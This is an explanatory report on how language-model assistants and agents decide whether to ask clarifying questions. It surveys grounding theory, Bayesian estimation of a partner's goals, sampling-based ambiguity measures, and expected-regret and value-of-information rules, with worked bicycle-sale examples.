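# Clarifying questions in language-model dialogue: when and how to ask what a partner wants

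## What a clarifying question is for

One party to a conversation asks a clarifying question to find out what the other wants or means, so that it can respond or act accordingly. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can ask such questions, but they often guess instead. Suppose a user types "Write a story," and the assistant replies with a plan for writing stories, followed by an example story. The user wanted only the story and now has to write back to say so. The assistant would have avoided this by first asking, "Do you want just a story, or a plan for writing one too?"

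*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate a pattern in WildChat and Bing Chat, two collections of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The models asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns, and in 45% they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. Users corrected the model in 18% of their own turns and reworded a request in 5%. In MultiWOZ, a comparison dataset in which a person plays the assistant, users made corrections in only 3% of turns. But the human assistants also asked for clarification in just 2% of their turns, so a low rate of questions is not a fault in itself. They may have chosen better moments to ask, or their tasks may have been clearer. The OpenAI models in the study are now old, and the exact rates have probably changed.

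In this report, the *partner* is the other party in the conversation, whether a person or another model. When the model works as a person's assistant, "user" is the more natural word for that person. The partner's *goal*, or intention, is what the partner wants from the conversation. The model cannot observe this goal and has to infer it from what the partner writes and from the situation. A *questioning policy* is a rule for whether to ask, what to ask and when to stop. Developers can write this rule into the prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts) or train the model to follow it.

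### Goals, facts and misheard words

David Schlangen's *Causes and Strategies for Requesting Clarification in Dialogue* (2004) distinguishes clarification requests, which are about something the partner has just said, from ordinary questions, which are about the state of the world. It sorts clarification requests by where understanding broke down, and only the last of the four levels concerns the partner's intention. A subway passenger who asks a stranger "Are you talking to me?" is unsure about contact. "What did you say?" signals a problem of hearing, and "Which Peter?" a problem of meaning. At the level of intention, a listener who has understood every word of "My mother is a lawyer" might still ask, "Are you trying to threaten me?"

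Typed conversation removes most problems of contact and hearing, so a language model mostly needs to clarify meaning and, above all, intention. But the line between a question about a goal and a question about a fact is less clear than Schlangen's definition implies. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked people to imagine a kitchen with several closed cabinets and a friend who says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The natural reply, "Which cabinet are the pots in?", asks about a fact, but it still clarifies the request because the answer determines which action gives the friend what they want. Participants could also reply "Why should I do that?", which the researchers did not count as clarifying. Making requests ambiguous raised people's stated likelihood of asking the clarifying kind of question by about 23 points more, on a 100-point scale, than their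 likelihood of asking the other kind. Being unsure what to do therefore made people favor questions that would resolve the uncertainty, rather than just making them more inquisitive in general.

A question's purpose is a better test of whether it is a clarifying question than its wording is. A question is clarifying if the answer could change which action suits the partner.

By this test even "Why?" can qualify, but it can sound like an objection. Schlöder and Fernández, in *Clarification Requests at the Level of Uptake*, study cases where a listener has understood a proposal but has not yet accepted it. In one recorded exchange, a speaker suggests that the other could pick up some fishing magazines while in the area. The other asks, "Why?" and the first retorts, "Well why not?" The paper's explanation is that speakers expect cooperation by default, so a request for reasons suggests that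 the listener has some ground for refusing. A negotiator who asks why a seller is selling may learn a good deal about the seller's goal but may also sound suspicious.

Clarifying questions also differ from follow-up questions, which build on something already understood ("Can you make it longer?"). In practice the two are hard to tell apart. When Shaikh and colleagues labelled conversations by hand, this distinction caused much of their early disagreement.

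### Common ground

The standard account of why people ask clarifying questions comes from psychology. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes conversation as a joint activity that depends on *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that both parties share and know they share. They add to it through a process called *grounding*. In one transcript, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan's first line only presented his question. A contribution also needs an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood, and Barbara's check was part of that phase.

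Understanding is never perfect, so people need a standard for when to stop checking. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is met when both parties believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". How much checking this takes depends on the purpose. Customers who phoned British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, which would be out of place with a piece of gossip. The standard can also differ between the two parties, as when a father keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood the rules of a game long after the child is satisfied. A policy for asking clarifying questions needs a similar standard. The partner's goal has to be clear enough for the action at hand, and booking a flight requires more certainty than telling a bedtime story.

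This account also explains why people make incomplete requests. According to Clark and Brennan, people try to minimize the total work that both parties do, from the start of a contribution until they both accept it. Saying something rough and letting the partner help often takes less work than composing a perfect request, so a vague request is reasonable if the partner does its share. The work each technique takes depends on the medium. Changing speakers is easy face to face but harder at a keyboard, so people put more into each turn. If the same holds for chatbots, the overlong answer in the opening example makes some sense, because it covers two readings of the request and saves a round of messages, although it takes the user longer to read.

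A wrong answer can also serve as a clarifying question, since it shows the user how the model understood the request and lets the user correct it. This is often the quickest approach when the reply is short. It works poorly when the answer takes long to produce or check, or when the model has already acted on its guess. Early misunderstandings also tend to lead to more. In WildChat, Shaikh and colleagues found that a turn had a 12% chance of containing an attempt to fix a misunderstanding, and a 30% chance if the previous turn had contained one.

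Grounding can also mislead users. Models often repeat a request back before answering it, which looks like evidence of understanding but may not be. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises a similar worry about clarifying questions. A user who has answered one may feel better understood and so check the final answer less carefully, even if it still contains errors.

### Horvitz's principles

Clark and Brennan described what people do. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research turned the same concerns into advice for designers, during a debate over whether software should act on its users' behalf or simply give them better controls. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, he complained that automated helpers guessed badly at what users wanted and paid too little attention to the benefits and drawbacks of acting. He set out twelve principles for programs that share the initiative with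 their users, several of which bear directly on questioning. A program should account for its uncertainty about the user's goals and choose its actions by weighing their expected benefits and drawbacks. It should use dialogue to resolve the uncertainties that matter, while "considering the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly". It should also limit the harm from wrong guesses, do less but do it correctly when unsure, and behave as people expect a courteous assistant to behave.

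His test case was LookOut, an add-on for the email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something in response. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it was in between, it asked the user. If the user didn't answer, the program waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The two cut-offs depended on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user, a calculation that later work on questioning has refined. They also changed with circumstances. For example, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone deep in other work, so LookOut required a higher probability before acting.

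When LookOut could not work out which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week. A system can thus sometimes avoid both asking and guessing by giving a partial answer that is right under every likely reading.

LookOut's task was easier than a language model's. It considered only one type of goal, scheduling, and its questions needed little more than a yes or no. A chatbot's user could want almost anything, and the chatbot could ask almost anything. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), which cites Horvitz's principles as a precedent, gives the example of a user who requests an image of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. Both questions would fill a gap in the request. But if the image is for a furniture catalog,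 which the request didn't mention, the table probably matters more than the food.

### Two settings

In the breakfast example, the assistant and the user want the same outcome. The user has every reason to answer honestly, even if some users cannot put what they want into words. The assistant has no stake of its own, so the only objective it sets aside by asking is finishing the task according to its own reading of the request. Asking does take the user's time and patience. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe a similar situation between people, in which a customer asks a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender can recite the whole list, which is safe but tedious, guess that the customer wants something non-alcoholic and name only those drinks, or ask what the customer wants. Whichever the bartender picks, success means that the customer gets a suitable drink.

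Sometimes the model and its partner have different goals, as in a sale or a dispute between friends. Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, built an agent (a model that acts in pursuit of a goal) for this setting. It keeps a short list of goals the partner might have, assigns each a probability, and computes its confidence from these probabilities. The agent prioritizes getting information from the partner when its confidence is low, pursues its own goal in light of what it thinks the partner wants when its confidence is high, and tries to do some of both in between.

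When an agent with its own objective asks a clarifying question, it uses a turn that could have gone to an offer or an argument. It does so in the hope that understanding the partner better will make its later offer more effective. Asking also carries risks that an assistant doesn't face. The partner may refuse to answer or may mislead the agent, and the question can reveal what the agent cares about. For example, a buyer who asks how soon the seller needs the money reveals an interest in timing.

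Xia and colleagues nevertheless expect this approach to help in two other ways. The agent should learn more by asking questions when its confidence is low, and being aware of its own uncertainty should lead it to take fewer rash actions that violate social expectations. Testing these predictions requires an environment with hidden goals, where someone scores both what the agent learns and how it behaves.

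### SOTOPIA

Xia and colleagues used *SOTOPIA*, an environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created to evaluate social skills in language models. Two agents play characters in a social scene, each with a private goal. The researchers wrote 90 scenarios and 40 characters with help from GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Each character has a personality, an occupation, values and a secret. Each scenario is matched with five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.

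In one scenario, both agents know that one of them is selling an antique chair for $100 on a patio and the other is interested. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, but neither knows the other's goal. How much else they know depends on their relationship. Family members, friends and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except the secret. Acquaintances see a few basics, such as name and occupation, and strangers see nothing. An agent therefore has more to find out about a stranger, though even a spouse's goal is hidden.

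The agents take turns, and on each turn an agent can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. The researchers chose this limit because people could usually finish the tasks within it. Each agent gets about ten turns, so every question uses a noticeable share of them. A human or a language model then scores each agent on seven dimensions.

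| Dimension | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its own goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the agent behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | How much new and important information the agent gained |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the agent kept its secrets and private intentions to itself |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the interaction helped or harmed the relationship and the agent's standing |
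| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the agent kept to social norms and laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the agent gained or lost materially |

Knowledge and Social Rules matter most for a questioning policy, and GPT-4's scores on both agree only loosely with human scores. Zhou and colleagues define Knowledge as "the agent's ability to actively acquire new information". The judge has to consider what the agent learned and whether it was new and important. These instructions don't single out the partner's goal, so a buyer who hears the whole history of the antique chair might score as well as one who discovers the seller's lowest price.

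The definition of Social Rules covers both laws and norms, such as not speaking loudly in a library. But the judge is asked only whether the agent "violates any moral rules or laws". A prying question is bad manners, but it is seldom illegal and arguably not immoral, so a judge who follows the wording closely may not deduct points for it. A tactful question can't earn points either, because the highest possible score is zero.

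## Estimating what the partner wants

To decide whether to ask, a questioning policy needs an estimate of the partner's goal and of how likely that estimate is to be right. A guess that is 90% likely to be right calls for different behavior from one that is 40% likely. Some researchers therefore have a language model list the possible goals and give each a probability. Others sample many replies or answers from models and measure how much the samples disagree.

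### Updating a list of goals

Before the conversation starts, Xia and colleagues have a language model (GPT-4o in their experiments) list three to five goals the partner might have, based on the scenario, the characters' backgrounds and the agent's own goal. The model also gives each goal a *prior*, an initial estimate of the probability that the partner has that goal. The agent's own goal is useful because the partner's often complements or opposes it. For example, a seller who wants a high price for a bicycle can expect the buyer to want a low one.

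Each time the partner speaks, GPT-4o estimates a *likelihood* for every goal on the list, which is how probable the partner's words would be if that were the real goal. Bayes' rule then multiplies each goal's prior by its likelihood and divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to one. These results are the *posterior*, which becomes the prior for the next message. The agent's *belief* is the current set of probabilities.

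Suppose an agent is selling a bicycle and considers three goals for a buyer, who writes, "Could I come by tonight?"

| Buyer's goal | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a low price | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 10/33, about 0.30 |
| B: pickup tonight | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 21/33, about 0.64 |
| C: assurance about condition | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 2/33, about 0.06 |

Goal B is now more probable than goal A, but A still has almost a third of the probability because a bargain hunter might also want to come tonight. The likelihoods here add up to one, but they don't have to. Only their ratios affect the posterior, so 0.02, 0.07 and 0.01 would give the same result.

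To summarize how sure the agent is, Xia and colleagues use a confidence score based on *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a belief is. The entropy H of a belief is −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the goals and p is each goal's probability. It is zero when one goal is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n goals are equally likely. The confidence score is

C = 1 − H / log n

so it runs from 0 (no idea) to 1 (certainty). With natural logarithms, the seller's prior has an entropy of 1.03 out of a possible 1.10, which gives a score of about 0.06. The buyer's message lowers the entropy to 0.82 and raises the score to about 0.25. This is still low, even though B is now twice as likely as A. A seller who bet on B would be wrong more than a third of the time.

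The agent compares the score with two thresholds to choose between asking and pursuing its own goal. Its prompt also includes the full list of goals and probabilities under the heading "Theory of Mind", the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think and want. A different, smaller model can generate the agent's replies, and Xia and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B. Neither model needs training, but the method requires extra calls to GPT-4o throughout the conversation.

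The confidence score depends on the length of the list, which is a flaw when that length varies. If the seller added a fourth goal and gave it almost no probability, the entropy would stay at 0.82, but the maximum would rise from log 3 to log 4. The score would rise from 0.25 to 0.41 even though the seller had learned nothing about the buyer, and a fifth such goal would raise it to 0.49. An agent with a longer list therefore needs less certainty to reach a fixed threshold, at least if the extra goals are implausible.

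Xia and colleagues also don't report how accurate the agent's beliefs were, only how the conversations scored. SOTOPIA records each character's real goal, so they could have counted how often the agent's top guess was right. They could also have checked *calibration*, meaning whether, for example, goals the agent called 60% likely were real about 60% of the time.

### Getting the probabilities right

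A program can easily apply Bayes' rule, and recent models can often do it themselves. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this with the game of 20 Questions and an invented task in which a model identifies a protein from experiments. When models had to answer immediately, their beliefs soon diverged from Bayes' rule, and they ended up giving the right answer a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner would. Letting the models reason before answering closed most of the gap, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner on a simple version of the protein task. On a harder version, where no exact formula exists, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal reasoner by writing and running code.

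But the protein task came with exact rules for how likely each result was under each hypothesis, which a conversation lacks. Nobody can look up how often bargain hunters ask to come by tonight, so the model has to guess the likelihoods, and if the guesses are wrong, correct arithmetic won't fix them. Suppose GPT-4o had rated the buyer's message at 0.05, 0.9 and 0.01 instead of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The order of the goals would be the same, but B would get 91% and the confidence score would be 0.70, so the seller would have concluded from one ambiguous sentence that the buyer was in a hurry.

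Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found errors of this kind in a much simpler setting. They showed seven open models a series of coin flips and asked for the probability that the next flip would be heads. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. If estimates of goals follow the same pattern, a model that asks a question when its confidence is low will ask too often if it is small and too rarely if it is large. The models tested came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are now old, and they answered without reasoning first.

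It seems wise to have a model rate all the possible goals in one prompt. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate chats, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of contradiction they tested. When they asked in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave contradictory answers in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in one out of 30. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes another technique, in which a model first predicts what a person would do under each possible goal and then compares the predictions with what the person did. For example, a seller's agent might predict that a bargain hunter would open with "Is the price negotiable?" Making predictions in advance may prevent the model from finding a reason why any message fits any goal.

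Repetition can also mislead an agent. If the buyer adds, "So is tonight OK?" and the agent applies the same likelihoods again, B rises to 87% and the confidence score to 0.61, although the buyer has said nothing new. Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if each message is separate evidence. Xia and colleagues have GPT-4o take the earlier conversation into account, which should reduce the problem if the model does so properly.

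Taking part in a conversation can distort a model's judgment of it. Samanta and colleagues had models read accounts of social conflicts and predict whom an online community would blame. Models that talked with the person telling the story favored that person more than models that only read the same evidence. This is a reason to have one model talk and another estimate the partner's goal, as Xia and colleagues do.

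### When the real goal is missing

Bayes' rule can only move probability between the goals on the list. Suppose the buyer wants a bicycle that will fit a daughter and asks, "Would it suit someone five feet tall?" This fits none of the seller's three goals well, so the likelihoods might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. After division, C leads with 43%, and the seller starts to talk about the brakes. The sum of the products is only 0.014, compared with 0.33 for the message about tonight. This is a sign that the list may be missing the buyer's goal, but dividing by the sum hides it. An agent could watch for unusually low sums, if the model rates every message on the same scale, or it could include "something else" as a goal.

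Models' guesses fairly often leave out the partner's real goal, at least when the models have to come up with the possibilities themselves. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reports simulations in which a robot did not know which goals its human partner might have. A small language model's first guess was right 56% of the time, and its top three guesses included the real goal 87% of the time. A larger model did worse, with 45% and 75%.

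Ma, Qu and colleagues argue in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) that a fixed list of goals is wrong for conversation because people develop their goals as they talk. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and add "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. Their method, GOOD, keeps several candidate sets of goals. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets and removes unlikely ones. In tests on shopping, household robotics and coding, agents that used GOOD matched users' wishes better than agents that didn't track goals explicitly.

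One version of GOOD asks the model which of two sets is more likely given the conversation, rather than asking for probabilities. It repeats this for other pairs and counts wins and losses. Choosing between two options may be easier for a model than giving a number, but a win rate is not the probability that a set is right. In the bicycle example, B should beat both A and C whether its probability is 64% or 99%. The results show which goal ranks highest but can hide how much doubt remains, and a questioning policy needs both.

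### Simulating the user's reply

When a user's only message is a vague request, the assistant has little to infer their goal from. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) addresses this with INTENT-SIM, a method in which the model writes a clarifying question and then ten replies that a user might give. A smaller model checks whether the replies imply one another, and replies with the same meaning form a group. Each group represents one possible goal, and its share of the ten replies is its estimated probability. The entropy of these probabilities estimates how ambiguous the request is.

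In one example, a user asks for a French translation of "There, on the trunk", and the model asks what type of trunk the user means. Of the simulated replies, 60% refer to a car's trunk and 40% to a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.67. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the replies refer to awards won and 20% to nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.50.

INTENT-SIM thus measures how much replies vary among the users the model simulates. It requires eleven generated texts per request and up to 90 quick comparisons by the smaller model, but it also produces a question the assistant can use. If the simulated replies omit a plausible meaning, the entropy will be too low. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) warns that such omissions make the final answers worse. The entropy also depends on which question the model writes. For the breakfast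 image in the furniture catalog, a question about the food might produce ten different replies and a high entropy, even though the customer cares only about the table.

Zhang and Choi measure disagreement between replies, rather than between answers, because answers can also differ when the model lacks knowledge. A model that doesn't know who won an obscure election may give a different name each time, even though the request is clear and asking the user what they meant would not help. Researchers often call a lack of knowledge *epistemic* uncertainty and ambiguity *aleatoric* uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) objects to the second label because aleatoric uncertainty is by definition impossible to reduce, and a clarifying question does reduce ambiguity. It suggests separating the two by experiment. The model probably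 lacks knowledge if a different version of it gives a different answer, and the request was ambiguous if adding a clarification changes the answer.

In practice, INTENT-SIM gained little from this distinction. Zhang and Choi tested how well it identified requests that clarification would help, using AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen request that would benefit above one that wouldn't. Random guessing gets 0.5. INTENT-SIM scored between 0.50 and 0.63 in six combinations of model and task, and it was the best of four methods in four of them. Its highest score was 0.628, for questions answered by GPT-3, where measuring disagreement between answers scored 0.625. When the researchers allowed questions on only 10% of requests, INTENT-SIM captured between 6% and 24% of the benefit of asking every time, while choosing requests at random would capture 10%. One reason for the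 modest results is that ten replies can split in only a few ways, so many requests get the same score. The models were also much weaker than today's.

### Comparing several models' answers

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) returns to measuring answers but gets them from five models. A program groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If the entropy is at least 0.45, the query counts as needing clarification. Even a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50, so the rule flags every query on which the models disagree.

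Disagreement between the models could still mean that some of them don't know the facts. CLAIM therefore uses another model to judge whether the query lacks essential information. If this verdict differs from the one based on disagreement, a further model decides. The two verdicts differed on 52% of the queries in the training data and on 28% to 47% of those in three test sets, so at least one of them is often wrong.

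The full procedure takes up to seven model calls for a clear query. An unclear one can take 25, because CLAIM also tries out possible questions. Creating 1,000 examples uses about 5.7 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The procedure would be too slow and expensive for a live conversation, so Yang and colleagues use it only to create training data. They then train a small model that needs just one call per query.

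Yang and colleagues found that using five models gives different results from sampling one model repeatedly. The table shows the percentage of queries each approach flagged.

| Test set | Actually need clarification | One model, many samples | Five models, one answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 61.9 | 53.9 | 77.8 |
| IN3 | 88.0 | 34.3 | 73.2 |
| CLAMBER | 50.0 | 31.0 | 61.1 |

A single model often repeats one reading of a query in different words, so it flags too few queries. Five models flag too many in two of the three test sets. These totals don't show whether either approach flagged the right queries, but the accuracy of the trained models gives some indication. On CLAMBER, where half the queries need clarification, a model trained on the entropy verdicts alone was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Training on the final verdicts raised this to 62%, and a further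 round of training raised it to 65%. The fully trained model reached 87% on IN3, where always asking would have scored 88%.

### How well stated uncertainty predicts mistakes

An estimate of someone's goal is hard to check when nobody has recorded the goal. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which the right answer is known. A person, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells an AI, the Worker, which pieces to place. The Worker can't see the target, but it sees 24 pieces, many of them similar. It is uncertain about which piece the Helper means, which is a narrower question than what someone's goal is, but it faces the same choice between acting and asking.

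The researchers marked by hand which piece each Helper had meant, then replayed the recorded instructions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In one call, the model could place a piece or reply in some other way. In a separate call with the same information, it gave a probability for each of the 24 pieces. GPT-4.1 placed the correct piece 53% of the time. In the separate call, it gave the pieces it placed an average probability of 55%, which was about right. When acting, it generated the piece's number with an average probability of 97%, which was far too high. Asking a model separately for its belief is therefore a much better way to estimate its confidence than using the probability of its action.

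The beliefs also became less certain as the instructions became vaguer. The researchers rewrote each instruction in several versions, from a full description with the piece's number to "Place the next piece." Each step towards vagueness raised the entropy of the beliefs by about 0.3 for GPT-4.1 and 0.5 for the two newer models.

All three models were more likely to hold off on placing a piece when their beliefs were more spread out. The correlation between entropy and not placing a piece ranged from 0.18 to 0.39. With entropy converted to the confidence score, GPT-5 averaged about 0.69 when it did not place a piece and 0.85 when it did, using images of the puzzle. The models did not always ask a question when they held off. GPT-5 asked for clarification after 17% of instructions with images and 24% with text descriptions. GPT-5.5 asked after 6% and 9%, and GPT-4.1 after fewer than 4% with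 either.

Entropy was much worse at showing which placements were wrong, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.67. Expressing doubt whenever entropy was above the median would have flagged 57% to 68% of a model's wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of its correct ones.

The main reason is that the model confused look-alike pieces without becoming less sure. Suppose the Helper asks for the pink clockwise spiral, and the board also has a pink counterclockwise one. A Worker that can't tell them apart should give each about half the probability, and the high entropy would be a good reason to ask. But when the researchers added look-alikes to the board, accuracy fell sharply while entropy hardly rose. The piece the model rated most likely changed on 38% of turns with images, usually to one of the look-alikes, and the new top choice got nearly as much probability as the old one. Entropy also failed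 to reflect errors in reading the images. When GPT-5 got a text description instead, its accuracy rose from 58% to 72%, but its entropy barely changed.

A model could also be confident and wrong about a partner's goal. A seller's agent that mistakes a bargain hunter for someone in a hurry may assign 90% probability to the wrong goal. If its policy is to ask only when its confidence is low, it will never ask the buyer.

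Poelitz and colleagues also tested what happens when an AI acts on such a weak signal. They showed 210 people recorded turns and asked whether they would accept the Worker's move. One group could see the Worker's board, and the rest saw only its messages. When those messages described the piece precisely, people accepted 57% of wrong moves and 79% of correct ones. When researchers who knew the right answers added an expression of doubt to some of the wrong moves, people accepted 36% of wrong moves and 74% of correct ones. When the model's own entropy determined where the doubt appeared, people accepted 50% of wrong moves and only 60% of correct ones. Neither of these last two figures differed significantly from the result with precise descriptions alone, so doubts placed this way had no clear benefit and may have led people to reject good moves. Clarifying questions based on the same signal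 would probably come at the wrong moments too, although a needless question usually does less harm than rejecting a correct move.

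## Deciding whether to ask or to act

### Confidence thresholds

An agent that has estimated its partner's goal must decide whether the estimate is good enough to act on. The agent built by Xia and colleagues uses two confidence thresholds. It asks when its confidence is below the lower one, pursues its own goal when its confidence is above the upper one, and does some of both in between. A single message can often do both: "Tonight could work. Is that what matters most to you?"

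The bicycle seller's score was 0.25 after the buyer asked to come by tonight, so the seller would concentrate on asking if the lower threshold were 0.4, but would combine questions with offers if it were 0.2. Xia and colleagues don't report the thresholds they used, explain how they chose them or test others. Thresholds are also hard to choose by intuition, because a score of 0.5 requires more confidence than the number suggests. With three goals on the list, the most likely goal needs about 84% of the probability to reach that score if the other two share the rest equally.

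Even well-chosen thresholds would have a weakness, because the confidence score measures how unsure the agent is about the goal but not how much a mistake would matter.

### Expected regret

Tsvilodub and colleagues use a different quantity, *expected regret*. This is how much the agent expects to lose by taking the best available action now, compared with acting on full knowledge of the goal:

Expected regret = Σ P(g) × [max U(g, r) − U(g, r*)]

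The sum runs over the possible goals g, each with probability P(g). U(g, r) is how good the outcome is if the goal is g and the agent takes action r. The action r* has the best expected outcome under the agent's current belief. The maximum is the value of U for the best action given goal g.

Suppose the seller can offer a discount, offer pickup tonight or describe the bicycle's condition, and each reply suits one of the buyer's three possible goals. A reply that suits the buyer's actual goal earns 1. Offering pickup tonight is the best guess because it suits goal B, which has a 64% probability. The table shows the seller's regret in two cases that differ only in what a wrong guess earns.

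| Buyer's goal | Probability | Regret if a wrong guess earns 0 | Regret if a wrong guess earns 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a low price | 0.30 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B: pickup tonight | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| C: assurance about condition | 0.06 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected regret | | 0.36 | 0.04 |

A buyer who gets the wrong reply loses interest in the first case, but in the second just says what they wanted. If a question uses up 0.1 in time and patience, asking is worth considering in the first case. The seller should act in the second, because even a perfect answer would be worth less than that. Entropy is 0.82 and the confidence score is 0.25 in both cases, so a rule based on confidence would have the seller do the same thing in each.

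A confidence threshold can also lead an agent to act when it should ask. An agent that is 95% sure of a goal would pass most thresholds, but if a wrong guess meant a loss of 10 rather than 1, its expected regret would be 0.5 and a question might well be worthwhile.

Expected regret also accounts for compromises. The seller might reply, "Tonight is fine, the brakes are new, and I can be a little flexible on the price." If this earned 0.8 whatever the buyer wanted, expected regret in the first case would fall from 0.36 to 0.2, even though the seller would be just as unsure of the buyer's goal. Horvitz's LookOut did something similar when it showed the user the whole week.

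Choosing between asking and acting requires someone to say how good each outcome is. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this by testing agents on decisions that are optimization problems, so a program can compute the best solution. The program also computes the regret from each fact the agent lacks, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. Few conversations have outcomes with such exact scores.

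### How much a question can be worth

The *value of information* of a question is how much its answer is expected to improve the outcome of the action that follows. This value is at most the expected regret, which is the value of an answer that reveals the goal completely and lets the agent choose the best action for it. Most answers leave several goals possible, and the agent still has to pick one action for all of them.

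Suppose the seller asks, "Does it have to be tonight?" and only a buyer with goal B says yes. After a yes, the seller offers pickup tonight. After a no, goal A is 83% likely, so the seller offers a discount. With the question, the seller chooses the right reply 94% of the time instead of 64%, so the question is worth 0.30. That is a little less than the limit of 0.36 and well above the 0.1 penalty for asking.

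If the seller instead asks, "Are you worried about its condition?" and only a buyer with goal C says yes, the seller will usually hear no and offer pickup tonight as before. The seller then chooses correctly 70% of the time, so this question is worth only 0.06, less than the penalty for asking it. High expected regret therefore shows only that some question might be worth asking. But if expected regret is below the penalty for asking, the agent can act without considering any questions.

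*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard proof that information can't have negative value, leaving aside the burden of asking. Intuitively, an agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. An agent that would do the same thing whatever the answer gains nothing from asking, even if it learns a lot.

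The proof assumes that the agent updates its belief correctly and then picks the best action. It also assumes that the question changes only what the agent knows. That assumption is reasonable for an assistant but often fails in a negotiation, where a seller's question can reveal what the seller cares about and leave them worse off, even if the buyer answers honestly.

### Testing the rules

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models apply this reasoning during conversations. At each turn, the model assigns probabilities to the user's possible goals and generates possible answers to several candidate questions. It estimates how each answer would change those probabilities, and therefore its best action. It asks the best question if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts.

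The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. They compared the value-of-information rule with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to decide whether to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence in its best action passed a threshold. The rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows how Gemini scored on a mixture of animals and diagnoses as the researchers raised the penalty for each question.

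| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The best confidence threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.5 as the penalty for each question increased, so a developer who tuned it for patient users would have to tune it again for busy ones. The value-of-information rule needed no tuning, but it performed worse than the best alternative at the two highest penalties. At a penalty of 0.20, its questions lowered the overall score, probably because the model's estimates of how much the answers would help were too high.

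The rule also accounted for the stakes. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points and correctly identifying an animal earned 1, while each question lost the agent 0.05 points in both tasks. When diagnosing, the agent kept asking for several rounds after an agent with a confidence threshold would have stopped.

Developers have to set a penalty for each question and a value for each outcome, even in the method that Dong and colleagues call parameter-free. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that these can be hard to compare, since a long answer wastes time while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible. Still, a user is more likely to have an opinion about how many questions are too many than about the right confidence threshold. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users state how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within the limit carry no penalty, and the penalty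 then rises to 1 at twice the limit.

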